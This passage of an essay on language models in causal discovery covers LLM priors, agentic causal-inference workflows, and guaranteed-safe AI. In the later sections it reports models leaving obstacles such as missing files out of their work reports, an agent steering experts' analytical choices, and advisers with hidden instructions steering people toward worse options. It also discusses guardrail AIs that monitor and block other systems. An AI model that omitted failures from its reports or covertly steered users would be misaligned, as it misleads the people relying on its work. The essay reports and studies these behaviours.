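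Because PC still bases every decision on the tests, bad guesses can't stop it from converging on the right answer as the sample grows. The simplest version improved performance by up to 5%, and a redesigned version by up to 30% when the guesses were accurate. The method can't help with the fatigue example, because reordering the tests can't reveal a direction that isn't in the data. It also wouldn't satisfy Zheng and colleagues, who want no language model involved in the algorithm's calculations. In a small sample, the model's guesses can still affect which lines PC keeps.

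### The case for a prior

Supporters of priors answer that data alone are often not good enough. Besides the limits of PC, *CauTion* points out that algorithms that search for the best-scoring graph can get stuck on a mediocre one. Supporters therefore see a language model's knowledge as additional evidence and argue that excluding it wastes information.

The cerebral palsy test seems to support this. Batool and colleagues report that PC had an F1 of 0.18 on the energy graph and 0.24 on the gait graph, and a neural-network method did about as badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.55 and 0.71 using only the variables' names and descriptions. But GES, another data-only algorithm, scored 0.50 and 0.79 on the same graphs in the LLM-CR tests. Unless the two teams prepared the data very differently, much of the gap came from the choice of algorithm. Experts also drew both reference graphs, which favours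 a model trained on the same literature they have read, although they did check the graphs against patient data.

A soft prior also addresses part of the provenance argument, because an analyst can report the model's and the data's contributions side by side. The table shows both contributions for the earlier fatigue example with 100 patients, using the BIC approximation.

| Question | Odds from the model | Data multiply the odds by | Final odds |
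|---|---|---|---|
| Does an arrow join inflammation and fatigue? | 9 to 1 | about 180,000 | about 1.6 million to 1 |
| Does it run from inflammation to fatigue? | 4 to 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

The table shows that the data settled the first question, but the second answer came entirely from the model. For a larger graph, the analyst could rerun the algorithm with all the model's probabilities set to 50% and list the arrows that change. Neither the table nor the rerun explains why the model gave odds of four to one, so somebody still has to look for the evidence behind any direction that matters.

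### Approval in practice

Clinicians did this checking in the diabetes study. Zahoor and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the variable labels and had it build a causal graph step by step. They then searched for published studies of the proposed arrows and dropped those with little support. Two clinical specialists separately reviewed the remaining arrows, with a summary of the literature, and then met to settle their differences. The arrows they removed included one from having had a large baby to diabetes, because they had doubts about its direction and about confounding.

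The procedure caught some errors, but it had two weaknesses. The team searched for the names of two variables together with the words "risk factors", which mostly finds associations rather than direct causes. The review also concentrated on arrows GPT-4 had drawn. The dataset's 62 variables make 1,891 pairs, and if nobody checks the pairs without arrows, the model alone has decided that those pairs have no direct causal link.

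The data could not show who was right. None of the 20 algorithms had an F1 above 0.16 against the reviewed graph, and two recovered none of its arrows. The sample was small for the number of variables, some of which had more than 70% of their values missing. Every woman in the dataset also had gestational diabetes, and selecting on a collider like this can distort the associations between its causes. The reviewed graph could therefore be correct for pregnant women in general and still fit these records badly.

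A materials study went further and used a language model's causal claims without describing any approval step. In *Causal Discovery from Data Assisted by Large Language Models*, Barakati, Molak and colleagues (2025) studied bismuth ferrite, a crystal with a built-in electric polarisation, with samarium replacing some of the bismuth. They used electron microscope images to measure the size, composition and polarisation of each repeating unit of the crystal. GPT-4 Turbo drew on papers about similar materials to answer whether one property caused another. A program converted the answers into arrows that the PC algorithm had to include in its causal graph or leave out.

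Barakati and colleagues consider the combined graph their most reliable one. They had no reference graph, but for the crystal without samarium, an algorithm that used only the data found much the same arrows. Both results included an arrow from the volume of the repeating unit to its lattice parameter, the length of one of its sides. The arrow looks backwards, because a volume depends on the lengths of the sides, and the team's first graph from PC had an arrow from the lattice parameter to the volume. A physicist asked to approve each arrow would probably have noticed this.

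The study also shows how easily a write-up can obscure provenance. The abstract of the March 2025 preprint describes "fine-tuning" ChatGPT on the papers, which would mean retraining the model, but the method section describes only giving an existing model papers to consult. Barakati and colleagues changed "fine-tuning" to "applying" in the September 2025 journal version.

### Are human experts any better?

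Human experts also disagree with one another, and they learn from much of the same literature. In *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026), 20 people acting as experts judged the causal links in the Asia graph from descriptions of its variables. They broadly agreed about some pairs and disagreed about others. The five experts who contributed to the Alzheimer's graph also disagreed substantially.

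Most published medical graphs lack the provenance that Zheng and colleagues want. Deng and Du found that researchers stated no evidence for the arrows in 70% of the graphs, and claimed to have evidence but cited none in another 15%. Researchers said they had drawn the graph at the design stage in only 36% of cases. A graph drawn later could be fitted, knowingly or not, to a result the researchers had already seen. A model's arrow is better documented than most human ones if the prompt, model version and answer are saved.

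The objection holds against anyone who would accept an expert's arrow without reasons but reject a model's. It doesn't make experts and models interchangeable, because people also know things they haven't read. In the study of online consultations, the workshop participants, not the researchers, named patients' English and digital literacy as confounders. *Building causal models in pain research* describes a procedure that uses this kind of knowledge. The team builds separate graphs from published studies, researchers' knowledge and the knowledge of people who live with chronic pain, then combines them.

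A language model could provide a fourth graph. If the experts drew theirs before seeing it, every disagreement would be visible, including arrows that the model had left out. Clinicians who start from a model's draft, as in the diabetes study, may overlook what it lacks. Drawing a separate graph takes more work, but experts could draw only the arrows that might change the adjustment set.

### Netflix's division of labour

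Netflix leaves the choice of confounders to people and automates most of what follows. Its open-source program, oci-agent, has run more than 100 analyses a month at the company since June 2026. In the process Chou and colleagues describe, a person, the "principal", writes a plan that specifies the treatment, the outcome and the confounders. A language model, the "actor", fills in a prepared notebook of tested statistical code and runs it. Another language model, the "critic", reviews the results and suggests changes. The principal can open the notebook and rerun any step.

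Netflix wanted to know whether using a new type of entertainment made members more likely to still be subscribed two months later. Given the plan alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a linear regression and wrote a polished report. The same model inside oci-agent produced an estimate a quarter as large. Early adopters tend to differ from everyone else, and most members had almost no chance of using the new type. The critic flagged this, and oci-agent's instructions were to exclude anyone whose estimated chance was below 10% or above 90%. According to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026), the critic also reported a failed placebo test, a kind of negative control.

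Nobody knows the true effect, so the smaller estimate isn't necessarily the right one. It also applies only to the members who remained after the exclusions, which may account for some of the difference. But both analyses started from the same list of confounders, so even if people choose that list, letting the model choose the statistical method can still produce an estimate four times as large.

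Chou and colleagues then used simulated data, where the true effects are known, to test how much structure Claude needed. They gave it the same plan for ten datasets with five levels of support:

1. the plan, a few rows of data and the location of the data file
2. the plan with all the data pasted into the prompt
3. the ability to write and run code
4. the same, with an instruction to use a recommended statistical method
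5. the full oci-agent workflow

At the first level, Claude's estimates were unrelated to the true effects. With the full workflow, it recovered the true effect in nine of the ten datasets and was more accurate and better calibrated than at any other level. On the job-training data, which were disguised to prevent Claude from reciting the answer from memory, the full workflow's median error was 19% with one survey and 52% with the other, harder survey.

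The workflow didn't perform best on every test. On data modelled on a school programme, Claude Sonnet 5 with only a prompt had a typical error of 0.059, compared with 0.103 for the full workflow. The true differences between groups were close to zero, so guesses near zero had low error even though they were almost uncorrelated with the truth. The team then built a dataset with larger differences, and the full workflow did better on it. Models stronger than either version of Sonnet are now available and may need less structure.

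These tests support prescribing the statistical method. They don't show that people choose confounders better than models do, because every level of support included a plan that someone had already written. Other evidence supports having people choose the confounders. For example, GPT-5.3 gave wrong adjustment sets for half of the questions that depended on them.

The critic accepted estimates from 192 of 231 simulated datasets and rejected the other 39. The accepted estimates had significantly smaller errors and better-calibrated confidence intervals. On the harder version of the job-training data, it certified only one of 20 estimates, which was sensible given their errors. Much of this performance could come from the diagnostics that the critic reads, which have fixed thresholds. For example, one checks whether treated and untreated people differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations on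 each listed variable. Chou and colleagues don't compare the critic with a simple program that applies those thresholds.

Such diagnostics check only the variables in the plan. If the principal leaves out a confounder, treated and untreated people can look balanced on the variables it included, and the critic may approve a biased estimate. A placebo test like the one that failed in the Netflix case might expose the omission, but a person still has to work out which variable is missing.

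## What can go wrong when a model's causal picture guides decisions?

A wrong causal claim does harm only if somebody acts on it, and several people usually get a chance to stop it first. Experiments from 2026 show how easily they can miss it: readers mistook associations for causes, and trained analysts adopted an AI agent's choices without saying so. However, no failed treatment or policy seems to have been traced in published work to a language model's causal graph, so the harm remains plausible but undocumented.

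### From an answer to a prescription

Medical researchers made this kind of mistake long before language models existed. Analyses of the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after menopause to a lower risk of cardiovascular disease. Nobody had falsified any data, but as Silicon Canals recounts, randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits limited to younger women.

Suppose a health service faces the same question about a new hormone that has not yet been tested in a trial, and uses a language model to help answer it. The table traces the claim that the hormone protects the heart.

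| Step | What could go wrong | Who could catch it | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model draws an arrow from hormone to heart disease | It learned from papers that treated an association as an effect | The scientist who asked | The explanation is fluent and agrees with the papers |
| The model lists confounders | It leaves out income | An epidemiologist | People tend to check what is on a list, not what is missing |
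| An agent runs the analysis | It can't open a file and works around the problem | A reviewer | The report doesn't mention the file |
| A second team repeats the study | It uses the same model and omits income too | A journal editor | Agreement looks like replication |
| A committee reads a summary | The summary turns "is associated with" into "reduces" | A committee member | Few members read the full paper |
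| Doctors prescribe the hormone | Patients get no benefit, or are harmed | Researchers running a trial | A trial takes years, and funders may think the answer is known |

The second row resembles the 15 statin graphs that all left out race.

### Readers who take an association for a cause

Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* describes a study by Isch, Dörr and colleagues, published in August 2026. They examined 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which record people at a single point in time and generally can't show what causes what. In 46% of the articles, the title or abstract still used causal language. The share rose from about 20% in 2000 to more than 60% in 2024. A program classified the articles, and checks against human experts suggest that it slightly undercounted causal language.

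The team then gave abstracts to 1,105 American graduates and asked some of the graduates to summarise them. It also gave the abstracts to GPT-4.1. The table, from figures in Silicon Canals, shows how often the summaries made a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, plus a note that the study can't establish causes | 64.2% | 41.7% |
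| Original, plus the note and feedback labelled as coming from an AI | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten to describe only associations | 49.6% | 89.8% |

For people, the note alone didn't produce a statistically significant reduction. Removing the causal wording worked best, but half the people still wrote a causal summary of a text that made no causal claim. GPT-4.1 responded much more to an explicit warning than to careful wording.

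These percentages measure what people wrote, which may differ from what they would do. When asked whether changing one variable would change the other, participants gave similar answers whichever version they had read. They were not scientists, as far as the team knew, and a medical committee might be more careful.

A follow-up tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 articles each. When asked for plain language or a study's practical significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than they appeared in the abstracts. A busy committee is likely to make such requests. Prompting for caution reduced unhedged causal claims to an average of 5%. Giving the models the full article instead of the abstract made no detectable difference.

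### Experts who adopt an agent's choices

Training in causal inference offers less protection than one might hope. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 causal inference practitioners. Each participant analysed invented data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They had to assess whether an advisory service made farms more productive, then recommend whether a farming cooperative should extend or end it.

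Participants made four analytical decisions along the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustment, or their changes over time
- whether to estimate the effect for all members or only for enrolled farms
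- whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

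The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. A separate coin flip determined which recommendation the agent favoured. This shifted participants' recommendations by 17 points, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, however, the agent's assigned preferences predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent could therefore influence a policy through technical choices made much earlier.

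Both options were always reasonable, so none of this shows that participants made mistakes. An ordinary review would therefore miss the influence. A reviewer would find no errors in the write-up and no sign that a different coin flip would have led to a different analysis.

The trial may exaggerate how much experts defer in normal work. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the agent had instructions to take a side, that the trial used only one task, and that the participants were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An epidemiologist who had studied one disease for twenty years would probably have more opinions to defend.

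An agent's help also has benefits. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Unless the two groups differed in other ways, an analyst who refused the agent's help would have been more likely to make a serious mistake.

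*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a smaller study by Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, found a less favourable pattern among 20 professionals doing the same data-science task with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of it. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may simply have delegated more.

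Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent should present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving its own. An analyst can get some of the same benefit by writing down a preferred adjustment set before consulting the agent.

### Many teams, one mistake

Science normally relies on different teams making different choices. If they reach the same answer with different methods, the answer probably doesn't depend on any one choice. This safeguard weakens when the teams use similar models, because similar models tend to make the same errors.

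KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues gave the agent no preference, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs. Two independent runs would therefore match on all five at least 83% of the time (0.91²), compared with 3% (1/2⁵) for two analysts who flipped a coin for each decision.

This agreement can also make a small bias look like a firm result. Suppose a drug has no effect on blood pressure, but every team's model omits the same confounder, which shifts each estimate by 1.5 points. If one study has a standard error of 2 points, its 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to 5.4, which includes zero. Averaging ten such studies reduces the standard error to 2/√10 = 0.63, so the interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.7. Averaging reduces the random error but not the shared bias, so the combined result appears to be strong evidence of an effect that doesn't exist.

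We only partly know how many teams share a model. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20% regularly used coding agents, but 86% of those used Claude Code. The survey recruited people by offering Claude accounts, which probably raised the 86% figure, and use of coding agents may have grown since. Researchers have documented the similarity between runs, but not a false scientific consensus caused by it.

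### When papers become training text

A model's causal claim can end up in a published paper, which can become training text for later models. The claim then looks better supported, although nobody has collected new evidence.

A simple calculation shows how a false claim could sustain itself. Suppose most existing papers state the claim, but only 30% of new independent studies support it. Suppose also that a language model always repeats the majority view, and that a share m of new papers copies the claim from the model while the rest follow their own data. The share of new papers stating the claim is then

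m + 0.3(1 − m).

This exceeds one half whenever m is greater than 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Above that level, the false claim stays in the majority forever. The 29% figure is only illustrative, because real models don't always repeat the majority and researchers don't always copy the models.

Researchers have measured several parts of this loop separately, but nobody seems to have followed a single false claim from a paper through a model and back into the literature. Isch and colleagues found that many papers overstate causation and that models can overstate it further when summarising them. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo learned invented causal relations better when its training text repeated them more often.

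The loop would be hardest to notice for claims that look too obvious to test. If a model treats the new hormone's benefit as established, researchers may cite it in an introduction instead of examining it, and each citation repeats the claim in the literature. Marking which claims came from a model would let later developers give them less weight. But most participants in the farming trial never mentioned the agent, so voluntary disclosure would miss much of its influence.

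### What a report leaves out

People who weren't present during an analysis depend on the report to learn what went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

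A missing file can change what a causal estimate means. Suppose an agent can't open the file that records when each patient's blood pressure was measured, so it uses each patient's latest reading. Many of those readings were taken after treatment began, so the analysis adjusts for a mediator and removes part of the drug's effect. The report lists blood pressure as a confounder, which is plausible, so readers have no reason to suspect the error.

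Ordinary software can record every file that an agent opened and every command that failed, without relying on the agent's account. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, notes that someone who hands an analysis to an agent needs to know which methods and files it used and whether others can reproduce the results. A log would show that the agent never read the dates, but somebody would still have to realise why the dates mattered.

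An omission doesn't prove that a model meant to hide anything. The model may have learned that short, confident reports get better ratings, or it may have failed to treat the missing file as important. A model that shaped its account to serve a goal would be more dangerous, because its errors would all favor that goal and might occur where people don't check.

People don't reliably notice when an AI adviser steers them toward a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some consulted an adviser with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option in choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by about five to eight. In the financial choices, 79%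 to 87% of the people who consulted them still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

The researchers supplied the hidden goal, so the experiment shows how people respond to a misleading adviser, not how often models mislead scientists without being given such a goal. An auditor could use a similar design to distinguish a mistake from a slanted account, by keeping the data the same and changing only the model's incentives or assigned goal. A slanted account should change with them, whereas a model that has misunderstood the data should keep giving the same wrong answer.

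### Systems that propose the next experiment

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) reviews "AI scientists", systems that suggest which experiment to run and interpret the results. Laboratories have confirmed several of these systems' findings, but the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Biological tests are slow and expensive and often give only part of the answer, whereas in mathematics a program can check a proposed answer almost immediately and at little cost. The review describes a division of labour in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it.

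*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two such systems: Robin and Co-Scientist, which uses Google's Gemini models. Anthropic announced a third project in September 2026, in which Claude agents searched DNA databases. In all three cases, people tested the claims in the laboratory.

| System and subject | Causal hypothesis | What people checked | What remains open |
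|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | The compound KIRA6 acts against leukaemia cells | Its effect on four leukaemia cell lines and a non-cancerous one | Whether it helps patients |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | Certain drugs reduce scarring | Their effect on small laboratory-grown models of the liver, where two of three worked | Whether they work in a whole liver |
| Robin, age-related sight loss | Blocking ROCK enzymes helps retinal cells clear debris | Treated cells, including which genes became more active | How the treatment works, and whether it helps patients |
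| Claude agents, virus DNA | An array of repeated DNA produces RNAs that direct a neighbouring enzyme | Whether the array produces short RNAs | Whether the enzyme is active or uses the RNAs |

The cell experiments directly test whether a treatment causes a response, because researchers change the treatment and observe the response. But they don't by themselves confirm the explanation for that response. Robin's analysis found that cells treated with a ROCK inhibitor had a more active *ABCA1* gene, which helps move fats out of cells. That increased activity might cause the drug's benefit or be a side effect. Researchers could test this by blocking *ABCA1* and checking whether the benefit disappears.

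The gap between a finding and a causal claim can be large, as in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which describes a system that Claude found with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technique, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

Agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), the agents scored 3,564 candidate families and filed 19 reports for human review. One agent noticed repeats while reading raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

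Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write that this suggests a system directed by those RNAs. "Directed by" is a causal claim, and they haven't yet shown that the enzyme is active. Researchers could test the claim directly by removing or altering the RNAs and checking whether the enzyme's behaviour changes.

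Outside experts reacted within days. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) reports that Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed the material and called it an exciting example of an AI contribution. Others objected that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) also reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found this pattern. He had regularly discussed his work with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies. This dispute is more about who deserves credit than about whether the finding is correct. If Mestre's team did find the pattern separately, the pattern is more credible, but that would not help show whether the RNAs direct the enzyme.

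### Will experiments and rival teams correct the mistakes?

Hormone therapy is a good example for optimists, since randomised trials overturned a belief that many observational studies had supported. Experiments can also filter out many bad proposals. Suppose a model proposes 100 causal hypotheses, of which 10 are true. If testing detects 80% of real effects and passes 5% of false hypotheses, 8 true hypotheses and 4.5 false ones pass on average, so 64% of those that pass are true. After a second, independent experiment on each of these, 6.4 true ones and about 0.2 false ones remain, so 97% are true.

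Rival teams add to this because they can benefit from finding each other's errors. The response to Anthropic's announcement shows how fast they can act when a claim is prominent. Cheaper analysis should also make it easier to check old results with new data.

Experiments can correct errors in the causal hypotheses a model proposes. They are less likely to reveal causal links the model leaves out, because nobody designs an experiment around a cause they haven't thought of. Many policies also can't practically be tested in a randomised trial, and repeated observational studies can all omit the same confounder. Corrections can also come too late. If a drug trial takes ten years, its results can protect future patients but not those who took the drug in the meantime.

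### Guarantees that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, proposes using three components to establish that an AI system is safe before it acts. A *world model* is an explicit mathematical account of how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of failure is below some limit.

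The proof is only as good as the world model. If the model's probabilities for the effects of an action are off by at most δ, then

true probability of harm ≤ proven probability + δ.

A proven risk of one in a million means little if δ, the error in predicting the effects of *actions*, could be one in a hundred.

The clinic with the inflammation marker and the fatigue score has a world model in which inflammation causes fatigue, with Y = 0.5X + e. An automated system will give patients a drug that brings every marker to two standard deviations below the old average. The specification requires that fewer than one patient in 1,000 have a fatigue score above 2. Under the world model, scores will average −1 with a variance of 0.75, and about one patient in 3,800 will exceed the limit, so the verifier can correctly prove from the model that the system meets the specification. But if fatigue causes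 inflammation, the drug leaves fatigue unchanged, and about one patient in 44 will exceed the limit. No amount of observational data would have shown that the model had the arrow backwards.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building good world models is hard, but they argue that a model needs to describe only what bears on the specification, and that an explicit model lets experts inspect assumptions that would otherwise be hidden inside a neural network. The model can also include uncertainty. If the clinic's verifier had to prove safety under both graphs, it would not approve the drug system until an experiment had settled the causal direction. A monitor could also compare predictions with events and switch to a safer procedure when they diverge. In the clinic, staff would soon notice that fatigue wasn't falling. Monitoring offers much less protection if the first sign of error is an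 irreversible accident.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a related system called *Scientist AI*, which explains the world but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Another answers questions by weighing those theories. The system could help human scientists. It could also act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

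This design is meant to prevent slanted explanations more than unintended errors. A system without goals would have no reason to slant its explanations, but it could still be wrong. To be safe, it must consider the true theory, or one close to it, and give that theory a reasonable probability.

Suppose the clinic's guardrail assigns an 80% probability to inflammation causing fatigue and 20% to the reverse. The average chance that a patient exceeds the limit is about 0.5%, well above the permitted 0.1%, so the guardrail blocks the system. If it instead assigns the reverse direction a probability of only 0.1%, an overconfidence that observational data can't correct, the average falls to about 0.03% and the guardrail approves the system.

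Bengio and colleagues reply that their system would treat a published sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact, which should make it less likely to absorb an error just because many papers repeat it. The system could also recommend the experiments that best distinguish the remaining theories. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, adds a more cautious rule for judging an action, which uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible instead of the average. At the clinic, this rule would block the drug system under the 80% and 20% probabilities. If the true theory had a probability of 0.1%, it might not count as plausible, and the rule could leave it out.
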